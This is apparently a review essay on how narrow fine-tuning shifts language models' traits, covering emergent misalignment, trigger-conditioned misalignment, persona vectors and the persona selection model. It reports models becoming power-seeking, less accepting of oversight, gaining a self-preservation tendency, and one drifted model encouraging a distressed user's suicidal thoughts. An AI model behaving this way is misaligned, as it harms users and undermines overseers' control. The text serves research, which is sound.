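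This is evidence against a single "evil" character that every kind of bad data brings out. It is weaker evidence that the inverted models have no coherent character, because a dishonest person may also deny being dishonest, and a model that hides flaws in code might be expected to describe itself as trustworthy. But Weckauff and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly unrelated directions, which suggests the two can change separately.

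### Changes of degree and changes by situation

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned its narrow training data better, but that some questions elicited much more of it than others. On two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' average harmlessness on each question correlated at about 0.30 with that of the pre-trained model, the version before any training to be an assistant. The differences between questions therefore come partly from the model's earlier training.

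In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to measure its effect. One set of test questions measured whether the model turned down resources or power beyond what its task required, and another measured whether it accepted being stopped or modified. The table shows the change in aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. Kaplan tested the model both with and without written reasoning before its answers.

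| Harmful share | Declining power, reasoning off | Declining power, reasoning on | Accepting oversight, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | −10.1 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | −17.2 |

These shifts are graded and uneven, and they depend on the situation, much as we would expect of change within a person. At a dose of 75%, just a few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the shift towards seeking power. Kaplan found little sign that good answers were concealing misaligned reasoning.

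Each row describes a separately trained copy, so the table doesn't show one model changing. The averages could also come from a mixture of two characters, one of which appears more often at higher doses. Kaplan's data could help test the mixture explanation, because he asked every question twice in six different wordings.

Fine-tuning can make a model's misalignment depend entirely on a cue. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the original experiment in which the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. It was then misaligned on other subjects only when the trigger was present. This resembles an if-then signature, except that the trigger has no meaningful connection with most of the behaviour it sets off.

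*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented word. Without the word, the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. With the word in its instructions, it scored near the maximum on all three, while its agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. These scores come from a multiple-choice personality test, so they may not reflect how the model would behave, but they show that a single cue can shift all five traits together. This is an extreme case of variation within an individual if the individual is the weights, but a change from one individual to another if it is the character.

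### Persona vectors and shared directions

While a model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one for honesty, researchers instruct the model to be honest in some runs and dishonest in others, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

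Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives d a length of 1. A model's reading on the trait is h · d, which measures how far its activations h point in that direction. A method called steering adds a multiple of d to the activations as the model writes, which makes it express the trait more strongly.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions, called persona vectors, for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and hallucination (making things up). Beckmann and Butlin report that these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and that steering with them could cause or suppress the changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use them to find individual training examples likely to change a model's character.

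The readings for different traits also tended to shift together during fine-tuning. One possible reason is geometric. If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to all of a model's activations, the reading on trait j changes by v · d_j, where d_j is the direction for that trait. The reading will change for any trait whose direction isn't orthogonal to v, even if the training examples were unrelated to that trait.

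In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven such readings, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, at every tenth step of training. They fine-tuned four models on four datasets and ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which determine choices such as the order of the examples. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in how the readings had changed by the end of the 48 runs. Along this axis, models became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which could have exaggerated this figure, but one axis still dominated after Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the overlap.

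This axis is the language-model equivalent of correlated change in people. Like a panel study of people, it describes how runs differ in their total change, so it doesn't necessarily describe how any single run changes over time.

Training on harmless data moved models along the same axis. In two of the four models, training on school mathematics moved the model in practically the same direction as training on bad medical advice, differing only in distance. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless answers shifted the readings about 70% as far as the dangerous ones did. Yet models trained on the harmless answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on the dangerous ones.

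Kaplan found the same problem with these readings. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, although the model's behaviour did not get worse. The harmful content added a further shift about half that size. When the readings for several traits change together, fine-tuning itself may be part of the reason. A study needs a comparison with harmless training before it can conclude that one trait has affected another.

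### Training one trait and measuring the others

Hunter and colleagues came closest to the experiment we would ideally run on people. They chose 24 traits, trained three models on each trait separately, and measured how the other 23 changed. In one method, the model learned from 50 example answers that expressed the trait. In another, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded based on how strongly they expressed the trait. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the trained one.

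To test whether human personality could predict these side effects, Hunter and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, forecast them from findings about how human traits correlate. This table shows the rank correlations of the forecasts and some alternatives with the side effects of training on examples (1 would mean a perfect match in order).

| Prediction based on | Correlation with the actual side effects |
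| --- | --- |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| Claude's own intuition | about 0.35 |
| The average side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| The same training in the two other models | 0.71 |

Human correlations are somewhat informative, but Claude did at least as well without instructions to use them. The 0.58 figure is more striking because it means many side effects hardly depend on which trait the researchers trained. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards its pre-trained version whatever the target was.

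Some effects ran in only one direction. Training a model to be honest and humble reduced its narcissism by 0.59 on the researchers' standardised scale, but training it to be narcissistic left its honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry. Training in cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what correlations in people suggest. Each run used only one seed, so some of these results may be chance. The example answers also never express only one trait.

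Hunter and colleagues also factor-analysed the altered copies of each model, treating each copy as a person. One factor included honesty–humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics, and another included agreeableness and caring about the user. This resembles the HEXACO model, which also separates honesty from agreeableness. The factors describe differences between individuals if each copy is a new individual, but something closer to correlated change if the copies are one model in different states. Either way, they do not describe how one copy varies from one conversation to the next.

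### Why human correlations don't predict an intervention

Fine-tuning is an intervention, so its effects depend on how the traits are connected inside the model. Suppose a developer could raise a model's honesty score H directly by making a small change to the weights, θ, in the direction that raises H fastest. Let ∇H be the list of how much H would change for a tiny increase in each weight, and ∇K the same list for kindness. With a step of size η,

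Δθ = η · ∇H

ΔK ≈ η · (∇H · ∇K)

Kindness rises if the weights that make the model more honest also tend to make it kinder, and falls if they tend to make it less kind. The equation includes neither the correlation of 0.46 between honesty and compassion across people nor any correlation across one person's days.

Applying the between-person correlation of 0.46 to a language model assumes that the model learned honesty and kindness as parts of the same human characters, and that training moves it from one such character towards another. Applying a within-person correlation assumes instead that training works like whatever makes a person more honest on a particular day. Either assumption may be partly true, but human data alone can't show that it is.

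The equation also implies that small training steps have symmetrical effects, since ∇H · ∇K is the same whichever trait the developer trains. This may help explain a result from Hunter and colleagues. The effect of training trait A on trait B predicted the effect of training B on A fairly well with GRPO, which rewards the trait itself (a correlation of 0.56), but poorly with example answers (0.18). Training on examples makes the model imitate everything about them, including their style, so the training doesn't follow ∇H closely. But real training takes many steps, and the symmetry holds only approximately even for GRPO.

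### Measuring structure within one model

Researchers would do better to measure how a model's traits are related than to assume that the structure is the same as in humans. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites studies in which factor models of human personality fitted language models' questionnaire answers poorly. There does seem to be something stable to measure, though. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), repeated tests of one model gave much more similar profiles than tests of different models, although the profiles changed somewhat with the language of the test.

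A suitable study would keep the weights fixed and place the model in a few hundred situations that allow both honesty and kindness to vary, such as commenting on a bad novel or returning too much change. It would collect two independent answers in each situation and score both traits in each answer. If H_s1 is the honesty of the first answer in situation s and K_s2 the kindness of the second, then across situations

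covariance due to the situation = Cov(H_s1, K_s2)

covariance between answers in the same situation = Cov(H_s1, K_s1) − Cov(H_s1, K_s2)

The first line works because the two answers have only the situation in common. The second line shows whether honesty and kindness rise and fall together when the situation stays the same, as they would if different characters sometimes answered. Different judges should score the two traits, because a judge who likes an answer may rate it highly on both.

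The next step is to repeat these measurements during training. Correlating the two traits across successive versions of the model would be misleading, because any two steady trends correlate, as they did in the pupils who practised unrelated skills. The researchers would instead need to train some copies in honesty, some in kindness and some on neutral text of the same kind and length. Kaplan's methods would help them judge small changes. He measured how much repeated samples from the same unchanged model differed by chance, and treated different wordings of a question as related rather than independent. With 30 questions in six wordings each, he could detect changes of about 3 to 11 percentage points in the tendency to seek power.

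A researcher can copy a language model's weights, train one copy to be honest and the other on neutral text, and compare the two. This isn't possible with people, because the same person can't both take a course in honesty and not take it. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance in training, and repeating it with other models would show whether the effect is specific to one model.

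## A language model as a population of characters

Correlations between traits across people are weak evidence about how one person changes, but they may be better evidence about how fine-tuning changes a language model. A language model has learned to continue text by and about a huge number of people, and fine-tuning could make it write as a different one of them, whereas a course in honesty has to work with the one character a person has.

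Predicting text well requires some knowledge of how people differ. If dishonest writers tend to be unkind, a letter that begins with a lie is more likely to continue unkindly. A model that has learned this between-person correlation will predict the letter better than one that hasn't. Fine-tuning on honest answers may then shift the model towards the sort of character who gives honest answers, and such characters are mostly kind. On this view, fine-tuning selects honest characters more than it makes existing characters honest.

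### The persona selection model

The idea is older than most of the relevant experiments. In 2022 Jacob Andreas argued that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever is writing, and the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a simulator of many characters, distinct from any one of them. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared chatbots to role-players. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, named the idea, without claiming to have invented it, and collected the evidence for it.

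According to *the persona selection model*, a language model learns a probability distribution over characters during its initial training. Each later training example, with input x and answer y, is then evidence about which character the assistant is. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of character c:

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) · p(y | x, c)

Characters who would probably have given that answer become more likely relative to the others. The result is still a distribution over characters, so a prompt can shift it further. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the assistant is one coherent character. It also allows for training to teach new skills.

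If this is right, a between-person correlation can predict a side effect of training. Suppose honesty and kindness are linearly related across a model's characters, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.46. If training raises the characters' average honesty by one point, and the training examples contain no evidence about kindness beyond what honesty provides, average kindness rises by 0.46 points. This happens even if honesty never affects kindness in anyone and the two only share a common cause, because selecting more honest characters also selects kinder ones.

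Real examples usually show more than one trait. A blunt verdict on a friend's bad novel is evidence of both honesty and tactlessness, so training a model on many such verdicts could make it more honest and less kind.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the characters a model might use as its assistant are malicious. Malicious characters produce code with security flaws in 20% of their outputs, and the others do so in 1%. After one flawed example, the malicious share is

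(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 69%

Each further example multiplies the odds by 20, so a second raises the share to about 98%. If malicious characters also tend to lie and make threats, the model will now do so too, even though the examples contained only code.

The result changes if the situation can explain the flaws. When a user asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, almost any helpful character will supply it. If both kinds of character would do so 90% of the time, the examples leave the malicious share at 10%. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, in which they rewrite the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

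The model may also have to guess the situation. Suppose no prompt mentions a lesson, but there is a 5% chance that all the examples come from a lesson. The probability of a single flawed example is then 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235 if the character is malicious and 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545 if not. The table shows how the malicious share changes as examples accumulate.

| Flawed examples | No lesson possible | 5% chance of a lesson | Prompt requests flaws |
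| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 12% | 10% |

The share in the middle column rises and then falls. Even malicious characters write flawed code only a fifth of the time, so a lesson explains a long run of flaws better than malice does. More bad data can therefore make a model seem less malicious if a harmless situation would explain all of it.

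The calculation predicts much faster change than real training produces. Even if only one character in a million were malicious, five independent examples would raise the share to about 76%. Yet after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only about a fifth of the time. The examples may be so similar that they count as only a few observations, or a malicious character may behave well in most conversations. Fine-tuning also may not be Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict view, that fine-tuning only updates probabilities, goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

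### How well selection explains side effects

Some odd results are easier to explain by a change of character than by similarity between the training examples and the test questions. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance saying that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to talk like the good Terminator from the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

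A systematic test is more informative than these cases, which are memorable partly because they are strange. If training selects characters, then instructing a model to be cooperative and training it on cooperative answers should have similar side effects. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the side effects of the two methods. When they put eight example answers in the prompt, the side effects correlated with those of training on examples at 0.67 in a pre-trained model, but at only 0.16 in the assistant version of the same model. The side effects of reinforcement learning and of training on examples correlated at 0.42.

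Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from complete, because the training method matters as well as the trait being trained. This seems fair, though supporters could reply that different methods provide different evidence about the character. They would then need to specify in advance how that evidence differs.

The weakness of explaining a model's behavior by its character is that a suitable character is easy to invent afterwards. Training in cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, which someone could explain by saying that it selected a pushover, who goes along with everything. If the models had refused more often, the same person could have said that it selected a conscientious colleague. Mischel and Shoda's theory of personality has the same weakness.

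Training may also change more than the choice of character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task, either answering a question about dice (heads) or helping to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pre-trained model typically gave both results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences seem to have affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

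### Tracing misalignment to villains

If fine-tuning brings out characters that a model already knows, researchers should be able to find those characters inside the model and trace them to its training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to do both in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison copies on good advice about the same subjects. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated test questions, depending on the model and the subject of the advice.

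They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler components called features. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment. But in all four models, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass safety rules. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the identity of an assistant.

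To test whether such features cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues strengthened about 30 promising ones in each model, one at a time, without harmful training. About a fifth of them produced misaligned answers. The most powerful, which normally responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect. Strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant also reduced misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, from 23% to under 2%.

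Different features produced different kinds of bad character. In one model, a feature led to declarations of world domination and another led to rigid pronouncements about how men and women should behave. This fits a population with several kinds of villain better than it fits a single switch between good and evil.

Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcasm, often in blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. The documents came from an open collection because the companies don't publish their training data. The search shows that the features respond to such text, but not that the models learned the features from it.

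Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned. When the documents were tidied up and presented as an assistant's answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment rose to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Similar synthetic data based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in the same model.

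Both the villainous content and its form therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers attach an existing character to the role of assistant, which is close to what the persona selection model predicts. It is less clear why the human-written documents failed. An author can describe a villain without being one, so a story may be poor evidence that the assistant is villainous. But random web documents also made the models incoherent, so the format was probably at least part of the problem.

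### Mapping the characters

A model's characters may not differ from one another in the same ways people do. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from *consultant* and *teenager* to *ghost* and *hive*. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five different instructions. The researchers averaged each model's activations for each role, much as others do to find persona vectors, and looked for the main dimensions on which the roles differed.

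Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The largest dimension was nearly the same in all three models, with dreamers, tricksters and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was very close to the professional end. On the next nine dimensions, it was much nearer the middle.

This dimension doesn't match any of the Big Five. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* were at the assistant's end, and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* were at the other. Moving a model away from its assistant character could therefore make it less conscientious, less calm and less agreeable at the same time, whatever the reason for the move. Because the assistant is at one end of the dimension, the model has much more room to move toward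 the other end than to move further out. This may help explain why unrelated kinds of fine-tuning have similar side effects.

The choice of roles must affect the map, just as combining patients with healthy people affects the correlations between symptoms. Another language model suggested the 275 roles, and a list without ghosts and hives might have produced a different main dimension. Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same dimensions in the pre-trained version of one model. They tested it on answers that the assistant version had written, so the result shows that the pre-trained model can distinguish these characters but doesn't show that it would produce them in the same proportions.

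A conversation can also move a model away from its assistant character. Models drifted when users made emotional confessions or asked about the model's own nature, but stayed in the assistant character when users asked for help with code. In one simulated conversation, a model that had drifted encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range on this dimension made such responses less common.

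### Do human personality factors appear?

If language models have learned how traits go together across people, the characters they play should show a human factor structure. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) used artificial participants to repeat the 2004 study behind the six-factor HEXACO model. GPT-4 wrote biographies for 310 characters, the same number as in the human study, and rated each character on 1,710 adjectives.

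Three of the six factors were coherent and resembled honesty–humility, extraversion and agreeableness. The other three were not internally consistent. Even the good matches shared few of their leading adjectives with the human factors, with an overlap between 0.08 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest loading was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in people, so the characters were more consistent than real participants. Results varied between language models.

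Models do better when they start from a real person's answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave several models the Big Five answers of 816 Chinese adults and asked them to fill in nine other questionnaires as each person would. The correlations between questionnaires closely followed the human pattern but were stronger than in people. Two correlations that differed by 0.1 in the human data differed by about 0.14 in Gemini 2.5's answers.

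Liu and colleagues suggest that the models act as idealised participants, who answer without random error. This could plausibly account for the size of the exaggeration, because if every questionnaire had a reliability of 0.7, removing the error would multiply the correlations by 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, and the observed multiplier was 1.42. But the correlations may also be exaggerated because the simulated people differed only in 20 answers. Real people differ in many other ways, which weakens the correlations between their questionnaires.

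Similar exaggeration appears in simulated surveys of opinions and behaviour. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), the link between believing misinformation and sharing it was much stronger among simulated respondents than among real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one study in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated too strongly, and another in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. If fine-tuning selects among characters like these, its side effects could be larger than human correlations suggest. For example, multiplying 0.46 by 1.42 gives 0.65.

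Comparisons between language models show a structure much less like the human one. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. One dimension accounted for 47% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It seemed to reflect how readily a model claimed feelings and bodily sensations, and how far it avoided socially desirable answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 new questions about habits that matter in chatbots, such as adding disclaimers. The answers formed five reliable factors, none of them equivalent to a Big Five trait.

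The models' self-descriptions were also only weakly related to their behaviour. In Contreras's study, they correlated at only 0.09 on average with ratings by people who had read the models' responses. The correlation for cautiousness was −0.14, although human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious. *Position* (2025) warns that human personality tests may lack measurement invariance between people and language models.

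These comparisons are only weak evidence against the persona selection model. They compare different companies' finished assistants, while the theory is about the many characters one model can play. Developers also train nearly all assistants to be helpful and polite, which leaves little variation in kindness for a factor analysis to detect.

### Real people, beliefs about people, and fiction

A model's training text contains real people's behaviour, their beliefs about one another, and a lot of fiction. Honesty and kindness may correlate differently in each. People may assume that an honest stranger is kind, and a novelist may make a liar cruel so that readers dislike him, even if the two traits are only moderately related in real life.

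Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They used about 77 million ratings of fictional characters by online volunteers to calculate how 385 traits correlate across 2,000 characters. They then found a direction for each trait in the activations of a Qwen model and measured how similar those directions were to one another. The similarities between directions correlated with the trait correlations from the ratings at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the researchers excluded pairs of near-synonyms.

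Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings measure shared impressions, not anyone's true dispositions. The ratings reflect both what raters believe about personality and how writers construct characters, so the match can't show which of these the model learned. The prompts also named characters as examples of each trait. Without the names, on a smaller set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.64 instead of 0.78. Knowledge of particular characters may account for some of the match, but probably not most of it.

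The model's traits varied mainly along two dimensions, competence and warmth, as do people's impressions of one another. Competence included being factual instead of exaggerating, and warmth included being kind instead of cruel. If a model represents honesty mainly as factual accuracy, training it to be honest might affect its kindness less than the human correlation of 0.46 suggests. Lying to a friend for personal gain is a different kind of dishonesty, and may be closer to cruelty.

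Researchers could test whether the correlations in fiction or those in real people matter more for a language model. They would find two traits that go together in fiction but not in measurements of real people, train a model on one, and see whether the other changed. Hunter and colleagues' forecasts, which were based on human correlations, were somewhat more accurate for the traits most strongly related in people (0.41, compared with 0.32 overall). Forecasts based on existing ratings of fictional characters might be more or less accurate than these.

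Some of a model's characters are not human. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI. They also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the initial training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

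Correlations between human traits can't predict what a model will associate with being an AI. For example, everyone who fills in a personality questionnaire is sentient, so human data can't show how sentience correlates with other traits. But when Hunter and colleagues trained models to claim that they were sentient, the models' tendency towards self-preservation rose by 1.10 on the researchers' standardised scale, the largest increase in a worrying trait from any harmless-looking training.
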